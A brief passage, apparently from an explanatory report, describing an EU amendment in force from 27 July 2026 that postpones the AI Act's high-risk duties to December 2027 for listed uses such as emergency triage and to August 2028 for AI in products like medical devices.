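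An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as many medical devices.
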